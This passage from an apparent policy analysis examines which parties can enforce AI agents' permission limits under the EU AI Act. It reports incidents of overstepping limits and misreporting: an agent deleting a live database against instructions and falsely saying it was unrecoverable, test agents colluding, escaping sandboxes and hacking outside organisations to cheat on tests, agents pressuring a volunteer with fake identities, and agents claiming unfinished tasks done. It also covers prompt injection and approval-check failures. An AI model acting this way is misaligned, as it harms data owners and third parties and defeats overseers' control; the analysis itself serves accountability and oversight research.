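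The office agent falls between these cases because it ranks applicants, although nobody built it as a recruiting tool. Regularly ranking applicants this way would probably count as a change of purpose, but it is less clear whether a single instruction from one manager would. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for such a change could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, which would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. If the threshold were high, an employer could informally rank hundreds of people without anyone being accountable as the provider.

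An agent can also start ranking candidates without being told to. If the manager asks it to prepare for Thursday's interviews, it might rank the candidates as one step. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changing a system's purpose fits this situation poorly, because the rule is based on the assumption that somebody deliberately chose the new purpose.

### The same agent with permission to delete

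Now suppose that the employer never uses the agent for hiring, and its only change is to let the agent delete files on the shared drive. The agent can now erase the payroll records, by mistake or because an attacker hid instructions in a document. The agent's intended purpose is still office work, so the change doesn't make it high-risk. Nobody's role changes, and neither Article 25 nor Article 26 imposes a new duty. Data protection law requires the employer to protect personal data against accidental loss, and product liability law may cover some of the damage, but the AI Act adds very little.

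If the agent already ranks applicants, the new permission to delete applications might matter. An employer that is already the provider has to consider in its risk management that the agent could delete applications before anyone reads them. If the software company is the provider, the employer takes over that role if adding the permission is a substantial modification. According to Schnurr, whether it is depends heavily on what the original conformity assessment anticipated. Adding deletion could be substantial if the software company assessed the agent with read-only access, but probably is not if the assessment covered deletion as an optional setting.

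Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that uses the vendor's settings to change how a recruiting system weights candidates. The risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed, and he leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. He also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. Covering every permission customers might want means more work for the provider, but if the assessment covers very few, customers can become providers without realizing it.

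An employer that tells a read-only agent to rank CVs can therefore become responsible for a high-risk system, while letting an office agent delete everything on the drive may change nobody's duties. This difference makes some sense because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An unfair ranking can deprive someone of a job, while a company that loses its own files has mostly harmed itself. But the hospital's booking agent could endanger patients, and the Act's purpose test does not cover that danger.

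### What the critics would change

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes companies can define a system's boundaries when they deploy it, and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Even the Act's accuracy requirement is hard to apply to many agents. They give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single decision is clearly correct, so the agent's provider has little to measure accuracy against.

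The amended Article 25 only partly addresses the "many hands" criticism that the companies sharing responsibility for an agent each know only part of what matters. It requires the original provider to share what it knows, but only when someone else takes over a high-risk system, and the original provider can often exclude this duty in advance.

Enforcement is also split between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities, which handle many of the systems built on them. If the ranking agent followed an instruction hidden in one applicant's CV and deleted everyone else's, a national authority might examine the employer's or software company's part, and the AI Office might examine how susceptible the model is to hidden instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such overlap could delay intervention, and that regulators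 lack the expertise and resources for the work. They also think occasional checks are unsuited to agents, and that regulators need better ways to monitor agents and stop them when necessary.

CERRE's criticism is more about the supply chain. Meyers and colleagues find that the Act's sequence of model, system and deployer is too simple, because companies now combine several models and services in one product. The Act barely covers the cloud and model platforms between model developers and product builders, although these platforms could be important for spotting risks. Agents fit neither of the Act's main categories well, and much of their risk comes from choices made at deployment, which would include the choice of credentials.

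They also point out that developers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor those models once they are on the market. Nor does the Act require these developers to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. If an office agent built on such a model deletes a company's files, the developer and the next company to give its agent the same permission may never hear about it.

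Meyers and colleagues would keep one main accountable party before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work. After release, they would have every company in the chain share the information others need to resolve an incident. They recommend general principles of cooperation instead of fixed roles, guidance on general-purpose systems, and a shared system for reporting incidents across industries. They also want the AI Office to clarify suppliers' duties and to reconsider relying on computing power as a measure of risk.

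In its 2026 work, CERRE asks the AI Office for practical criteria and examples of when a modification is substantial or a purpose has changed. Its *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also recognises that a provider may be unable to identify every company further up its supply chain, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposes passing information through existing contracts, with voluntary model contract terms from the AI Office, and sending the most sensitive material only to regulators.

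This would help an employer that needs to know how its office agent tends to fail. It is less useful to a small business that accepts a supplier's standard terms, because the supplier can ignore voluntary model contract terms. Microsoft supported both the 2025 and 2026 CERRE projects, Amazon supported the 2025 one, and Apple supported the 2026 one. All three companies might prefer flexible contracts to fixed duties, though CERRE states that the views are the authors' own. Better information alone would not oblige anyone to remove an excessive permission. An incident-sharing system might come closest to doing so if it showed operators which permissions had caused trouble elsewhere.

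The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. An example in which the only change is a new permission would be useful in both.

### The planned investigations

The first major test of the AI Office's powers concerns model developers running their own agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

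The AI Office gained its formal powers over model developers on August 2. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but in this case it went further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the EU was investigating the two companies. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, said that the office's requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how the developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is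 close to asking what permissions the developers gave their own agents.

The Commission could open formal investigations in December, or the decision could be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

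The main legal obstacle is the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that these provisions together may leave unreleased models outside the developer's duties, even when they pose systemic risk. This matters because OpenAI itself reported that the model with the broadest confirmed role in its incident was a research model used only internally. By September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) was reporting legal experts' doubts about how far the EU's powers extend.

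Others read the exemption more narrowly. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases to the public. Apollo Research takes the exemption to cover only the time before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, a model that a developer's staff already use for their daily work might no longer be exempt. But Apollo acknowledges that the Act may not cover internal models at all. Schnurr notes that the exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. However, an unplanned escape from a closed test probably doesn't count as such testing.

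People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be the Commission's best argument if it can tie the failure to models already on the EU market. Developers must assess the risks of those models, and a related model's escape could be evidence that they assessed those risks poorly. The Commission would then not have to show that the Act covered the test itself. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report its incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

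According to a Commission notice reposted by the European Office of Cyprus, companies and others have asked for clearer guidance on how the research exemptions work. If a broad reading of these exemptions prevails, the Act will constrain developers least when they test unreleased models on their own systems, which is also when they control the agent's model, harness, tools and credentials.

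## Which party can enforce a permission limit

A duty to limit an agent's access achieves little if the company that bears it cannot apply the limit. A developer that tests an agent on its own systems has more control over it than most other parties do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually assumes a regulated firm knows the risks of its activity and can control them. They argue that, with agents, no company in the supply chain has complete information.

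Controlling a permission means being able to set a limit, see whether the agent keeps to it, stop an action that would break it, and withdraw access afterwards. Different companies often hold different parts of this control. For example, a builder may decide that its agent must never send email but depend on a platform provider to block any attempt to do so.

The table shows how these abilities apply in the four arrangements described earlier. The service that receives the agent's requests, such as Gmail, has the same abilities in all four.

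| Arrangement and party | Set a limit | See whether the agent keeps it | Stop an action | Withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hosted model: model developer | No | Partly | Only before the model's reply leaves its servers | Only to the model |
| (a) Hosted model: operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the issuing service |
| (b) Managed platform: platform provider | Defaults and available settings | Yes, for tools it runs | Yes, for tools it runs | Only its stored copy of a credential |
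| (b) Managed platform: operator | Yes, within those settings | Yes, through the platform's records | Yes, if it requires approval or runs the tool | Yes, through the issuing service |
| (c) Open-weight model: model developer | No | No | No | No |
| (c) Open-weight model: operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the issuing service |
| (d) Developer's own agent, used internally: model developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
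| (d) Developer's own agent, sold as a product: model developer | Defaults and available settings | Partly | Yes, for calls that pass through its checks | To the product and to credentials it stores |
| (d) Developer's own agent, sold as a product: customer | Yes, within those settings | Yes, if it collects the records | Yes | Yes |
| All four: receiving service | Yes, by the scopes it offers | Only requests that reach it | Yes | Yes |

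### A hosted model

When a developer hosts the model, the developer's servers handle the list of tools and each proposed call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, those servers also receive the result the operator sends back, but never the code behind the tool. The credential and its scope normally stay with the operator too.

Anthropic's servers would therefore process the mail assistant's proposal to forward a message to the attacker's address, but they would receive nothing that showed whether the token allowed sending. The tool's description is weak evidence because the operator wrote it, and a function described as archiving messages could delete them. The developer could refuse every request that lists a send function, but that would also block assistants that are supposed to send mail.

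The developer can stop an action only while the model's reply is still on the developer's servers, for example by ending the reply with a refusal. After that, only the operator's code or the receiving service can stop it. The developer can also stop serving the operator, but the agent's access token remains valid.

The operator has all four abilities. It chooses the tools and the credential, can log every call and result (though the logs may go unread), can discard a call before running it, and can have the issuing service revoke the token.

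A model developer cannot enforce a limit on an agent's permissions if it has to guess whether the customer has set one. Anthropic had trouble working out what its customers' agents were doing when it had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public interface for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. But it could not reliably link separate requests into one agent's session, or tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated.

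Developers have more control over tools they run themselves. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers. OpenAI can call a remote tool server for an operator, who supplies an access token with each request. OpenAI does not store the token, and it asks for approval before sharing data with the server unless the operator changes that setting.

A developer can also require a broader permission than the task needs. OpenAI's older Gmail connector, which it has deprecated for newer models, offers tools only for searching and reading mail and viewing the user's profile. Yet the mail tools require a scope that also allows modifying messages. The equivalent Outlook tools require only read permission.

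### A managed platform

On a managed platform, the host may hold both the credential and a record of what it permits. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how customers store their users' credentials with Anthropic, which adds them to the agent's requests and can renew expired tokens. In its Slack example, the renewal settings list permission to read channels and write messages. A fixed key has no such list, so the host may have no record of what the key permits.

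Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why Anthropic stores tokens outside the container where the agent's code runs. In an earlier design, the container held both, so an attacker could obtain the tokens by getting the model to read its own environment. Now a separate proxy fetches the token and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles the token. This makes the token much harder to steal but does less to prevent misuse. For example, a customer can restrict a key so that it is sent only to GitHub, but the agent can still use it to delete anything there that the key's permissions allow.

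The platform provider can block calls to the tools it runs. Anthropic's optional server-side check does this by comparing each call with what the operator has asked for. However, Anthropic warns that the check treats everything in the operator's own messages as the operator's intent, so an operator that includes an outsider's text in those messages may get a harmful call approved. The platform records whether it allowed, denied or paused each call, so the operator can track the outcomes.

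Withdrawing access can take several steps. When an operator tightens a tool's policy on Anthropic's platform, the change affects only sessions that start afterwards. Deleting a stored credential does affect running sessions, because Anthropic rechecks credentials periodically. On OpenAI's platform, deleting a credential neither stops a running session nor revokes the token with the service that issued it, so the operator also has to stop the session and revoke the token.

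Operators can enforce some permission limits themselves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option for customers to run tools on their own infrastructure, with their own network rules and logs, while Anthropic still runs the loop that directs the agent.

If the platform provider and the model developer are different companies, the developer is in much the same position as in arrangement (a), with the platform as its customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models and is configured by the businesses that use it. Those businesses cannot inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot is unable to anticipate every use.

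### An open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can train it before release and attach a licence. After release, the developer has none of the four abilities, because it doesn't see the agent's calls and cannot recall the model files.

The operator has all four abilities, and may be the only party that sees the agent's calls apart from the services that receive them. If the operator instead rents the model from a hosting company, that company can see and stop roughly what a developer can in arrangement (a). The company can also end the operator's access, but the operator can download the same model and continue.

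If a law required developers to keep every customer's agent within its permissions, the developer of an open-weight model could therefore comply only by not releasing it. Some people would welcome that. But whether to allow open-weight models is a much larger question than who should limit a mail assistant, and legislators should decide it openly, not as a side effect of a rule on permissions.

### The developer's own agent

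A developer that runs an agent internally has all four abilities, except over outside services, but may still misjudge what the agent can bring about. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), an article by Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes an agent that helps the company respond to security incidents. The agent could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but could not change code. In November 2025 staff moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, it found the cause and, with no person present, used Slack to ask a second agent, which could write code, to fix it.

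A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic now uses this sort of cooperation routinely. The first agent never exceeded its own credentials, but it benefited from a permission it lacked by asking an agent that had it. A company that limits each agent separately therefore also has to consider what its agents can ask of each other.

When a developer sells an agent, it shares the ability to enforce permission limits with the customer. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a customer's administrator chooses which connectors staff can use and can remove single actions, such as deletion, from each one. The administrator can also disable connectors for the whole organisation with one switch, including in active sessions. The customer can also send a record of every tool call to its own security systems.

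Anthropic built these controls and handles the connector tokens in remote sessions, so it can stop calls that pass through its servers. It sees less of what is on the customer's own laptops and in the customer's accounts. Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line could still delete a record even if the administrator has removed deletion from the connector.

### What a developer can do without the credentials

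A developer that never handles a credential can still influence its use through training, default settings, usage terms and account suspension.

Training has become more effective, at least against prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each against several models. With permission prompts switched off and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03%. An operator that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to one of Anthropic's latest models would have prevented most of these attacks without changing any permissions, which is good evidence for giving developers some duty.

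But a test covers a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who fails can write another message. This test also didn't measure mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file. A token without permission to send messages prevents the agent from sending one, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake.

A developer can reach many users at once by changing a default. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An automated check now reviews risky calls in place of the user, and it is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. A user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The default therefore protects people who keep it, but it doesn't bind an operator that wants looser limits.

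A model developer's usage terms can forbid needless access, but the developer can enforce them only if it learns that a customer has broken them, and it usually can't see the credential the agent uses. Suspending the customer's account is more forceful, but an operator might have the agent running again within minutes, using the same credential with another company's model. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they studied explicitly let users choose between models from different companies. Suspension also cuts off everything else the customer does with the model, so a developer would probably hesitate to do it over one broad credential.

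### How well people catch dangerous actions

Operators and users often rely on a person to approve or block an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Pik (2026), in a security vendor's blog post titled *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, restates this as 93% approved "without reading", but Anthropic gave no figure for how many prompts users read. It did warn that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention.

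Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users' approval rate for Claude's commands had reached 97%. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a user who caught every dangerous one would still approve 99%, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. That suggests they give plans more thought than commands, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

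In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

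The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, though they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also promoting the product that did better. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start in a mode that skips the prompts.

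The automated check makes mistakes too. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Anthropic had collected from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That seems sensible, since people are more likely to read approval prompts if they see two a day than if they see two hundred. A regulator shouldn't accept an approval step as a substitute for a credential with narrow permissions, particularly for an agent that generates frequent prompts.

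The model can also stop and ask. Anthropic's study of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks. Pik gives a rate of 16.4% of turns on complex tasks and credits it to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which does not give that rate.

Claude also classified its reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it requested missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A request for a credential gives a person a chance to refuse, but it may also lead them to grant more access than the operator intended. An operator still can't rely on a model to ask about a danger it doesn't recognise.

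### The service that receives the request

The tool's owner and the service that issues the token can often enforce a limit better than the operator or the model developer, because their refusal doesn't depend on the model, the harness or a person's attention. They can also withdraw access completely. Solace, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, tells customers that an agent's next attempt to use a credential fails once someone revokes that credential with the tool's provider.

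An access service can also set very narrow limits. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes a system that combines what the person behind the agent may do (H), the most the agent may ever do (C) and what the current session may access (S). The agent gets only the permissions that appear in all three:

agent's permissions = H ∩ C ∩ S

Suppose an engineer can read and delete records in two databases. The company limits the agent to reading, and the session covers only the first database. The agent can then only read the first database, even if the engineer asks it to delete something. But somebody at the company still has to write the limit and decide what access each session needs, because the service has no information about the agent's task.

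Arkose Labs found that few agents identify themselves to the services they use. An agent working in a browser where the user has already signed in may need no token of its own, so the website may let it do everything the user can. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, while six explicitly present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a site can verify where they came from. Without a reliable way to identify an agent, a website can't easily give it less access than its user.

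It also seems unfair to make the service answer for the whole problem. As Staufer and colleagues note, a website's owner may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. A bank that never invited agents shouldn't have to work out what each one is for. A narrower duty would be easier to justify. A service that issues tokens to agents could be required to offer permissions that separate reading from writing and drafting from sending, enforce them, and cancel them promptly on request. The operator would still have to choose the right permissions. Gmail may not offer these permissions without a rule, because it would bear the cost of maintaining more scopes, mostly for the benefit of other companies' customers.

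### What a regulator can inspect

A regulator can hold a company to a limit only if it can find out what the limit is, and public documents often don't help. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for business workflows had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries missing, compared with 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics.

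Nine of the 30 agents also had no documented guardrails, and only nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that act autonomously had none. On some business platforms, a customer can't stop a single agent without stopping all of its agents or withdrawing the whole deployment, which might make an operator slow to stop one that is misbehaving.

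The researchers did not test the agents, so an agent may have controls that they found no documents for. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The survey describes the market at the end of 2025, and some of these products have probably changed since then. A regulator with the power to demand documents could fill many of the gaps. It could begin with the model developers, since nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. But Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about a model alone may give regulators false assurance about the agents built on it.

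Even complete documentation of a product wouldn't show which credentials a particular business has given it. For example, a regulator can't learn from the public information on Claude Code whether somebody has left a cloud token in a project folder. To find out, the regulator would have to inspect the operator's systems or ask the services that issued its tokens. An issuing service usually has a record of which scopes it granted and when, and the operator can't alter that record after an incident.

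## What incidents show about where limits failed

After something goes wrong, an issuing service's records can show what an agent had permission to do, but they don't settle who should answer for the harm. To decide that, it helps to ask which permission was too broad, who granted it, whether a narrower one would have prevented the harm, and whether the harm would still have happened if the model had behaved differently.

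Often either a narrower permission or a better-behaved model would have prevented the harm. In those cases the operator and the model developer each had a chance to stop it, and one's failure doesn't excuse the other's.

### Replit and Binance

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit, an agent platform provider, supplies the harness, hosting and database, and rents models from other companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without his approval. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

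The design of Replit's platform gave the agent the excessive permission, which was the power to change live data during development. Lemkin told the agent what he authorised, but this did not change what it could do. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

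A model that obeyed Lemkin would also have prevented the deletion. But Replit could fix the database for all its customers at once, and the fix will still work if Replit switches to another company's model. The case therefore supports placing a duty on platform providers more than on customers like Lemkin, who had already asked the model for the right limit, as a customer naturally would.

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism reported the same month that, according to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, with steps that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own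 AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that only the use of Binance's own AI tool was new, and that the other steps needed no AI.

As the operator, Binance was in the best position to limit what the tool could reach. Tighter access would have made the tool less useful to the thieves, but people willing to stage job interviews might well have found another way in. The model's behaviour also explains less here than in Replit's case. A model that resisted hijacking might have slowed the thieves down, but they had chosen the target and planned the theft themselves.

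### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had trained the models and ran the agents, the closed environment they worked in and the controls on what they could reach. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off safeguards that its customers get. Other parties had smaller roles. JFrog made the package-storage software whose flaws the agents exploited, and some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet.

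The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service and gave many of them the same shared credential. OpenAI reports that from May, agents used that credential to leave each other messages, which required no hacking. In late June, some of them gained administrator access to the service.

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. It restarted the tests on July 7.

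The next day, the agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Between July 10 and July 13, they used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after another alert.

OpenAI's report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face came out on the same day as an independent analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). For that analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from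 each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test.

A narrower credential would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI had already removed the shared credential, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents could use the main message board with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Cutting the agents off from the package service would have closed the route they used, and OpenAI did this after the attack. This is a harder case for least privilege than the mail assistant because the agents needed packages and turned an ordinary permission into much broader access.

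The models' behaviour was a necessary cause, but OpenAI's choices as operator encouraged it. The test has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, and some may be impossible. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A model's tendency to misbehave therefore depends partly on the software and instructions around it, which an operator often writes.

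There is much better independent evidence about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's controls. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how effective the company's safeguards were and how the behaviour arose in training. Most of what is publicly known about the credential and the missed alerts comes from OpenAI itself.

### Anthropic, Meta and a government tester

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic started looking for similar cases in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity.

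In all four cases, the excessive permission was internet access, which nobody had granted deliberately. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, much like those the NSA found between cloud providers and their customers.

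Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September it had changed its mind. It had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its incident, with stronger hints that the systems it was attacking were real. The hints did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

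In the first account, responsibility falls mostly on whoever set up the test, while the revised account also treats the training as a cause. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the permission and the behaviour were both necessary causes. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better training seems to have helped, although the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

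Meta's case looks similar, but there is less information about it. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Isolation would have stopped the model from reaching its victim, but without the full retrospective that Meta promised, it is harder to judge how the model reasoned about the target.

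In these three companies' incidents, the model developer was also the operator, though Irregular shared that role in two of them. The roles were separate in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates companies' models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

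AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. Limiting them to downloads from chosen sites would have prevented most of what they did, and AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other tests. It admits it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

The models behaved very differently with the same access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. This is the best evidence in these cases that the choice of model matters when permissions stay the same. The comparison is imperfect because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and the best-behaved models may simply have been less capable.

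After these incidents, Anthropic placed conditions on outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to block internet access by default, check the block before every test, keep keys outside the test environment and monitor each run as it happens. Here the model developer sets permission limits for operators, which it mostly cannot do for ordinary customers. Anthropic can do this with testers because there are few of them, it knows what they are testing, and they depend on it for early access. The conditions don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards.

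### Agents with almost every permission

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that had far more access than they needed. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and gave each its own virtual machine. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions.

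Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe habits on to other agents. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Some attacks also failed. For example, one agent refused to help someone send email under a false identity, although it had very broad access.

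One case shows that too few functions can be as dangerous as too many. Someone had asked an agent to keep information confidential, but nobody had given it a tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. A tool that only deletes one message would have been much safer than a command line, and OWASP also advises using narrow tools like this.

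Shapira and colleagues leave open who is responsible for such harms and ask legal scholars and policymakers to take up the question. Their definitions help explain why it is difficult. The "owner" sets up the agent and controls its permissions, and the "provider" trains the model, but both shape how the agent behaves. A "non-owner" may give the harmful instruction while posing as someone else, and the agent may have rewritten its instructions since the owner last read them. The defined roles also leave out the people who maintain OpenClaw, although their design allows such rewriting.

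The study gives a clearer answer about permissions than about responsibility as a whole. The researchers granted the agents' access and could have granted less with the same set-up, such as read-only access to a calendar. But they did not run the same attacks on agents with narrow permissions, so it is unknown how many of the eleven failures narrower permissions would have prevented. The study also can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure.

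### What 1,901 incidents can tell a regulator

For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They used a language model to label each incident with the kind of harm, who suffered it and which organisations provided or deployed the system, as the EU AI Act defines those roles. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a person's.

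The researchers mainly asked whether companies had warned investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, so the researchers compared the incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. In half of those, the company disclosed that kind of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, including errors and attacks, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes.

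An agent that misuses a permission would probably count as a system failure, the category that companies disclose best. But a company could get credit for a very general warning. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An investor couldn't learn from such a sentence whether the company's agents can delete customer records.

The headline figures also don't show whether providers or deployers caused more harm. The study links an incident to a company if the company either provided or deployed the system, and none of its four labels records what access the system had or who granted it. A regulator therefore can't use the 67% to decide whether a model developer or an operator should answer for a credential. The two language models that labelled the incidents also agreed less consistently on deployers than on providers, possibly because news reports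 more often name the maker of an AI product than the business using it.

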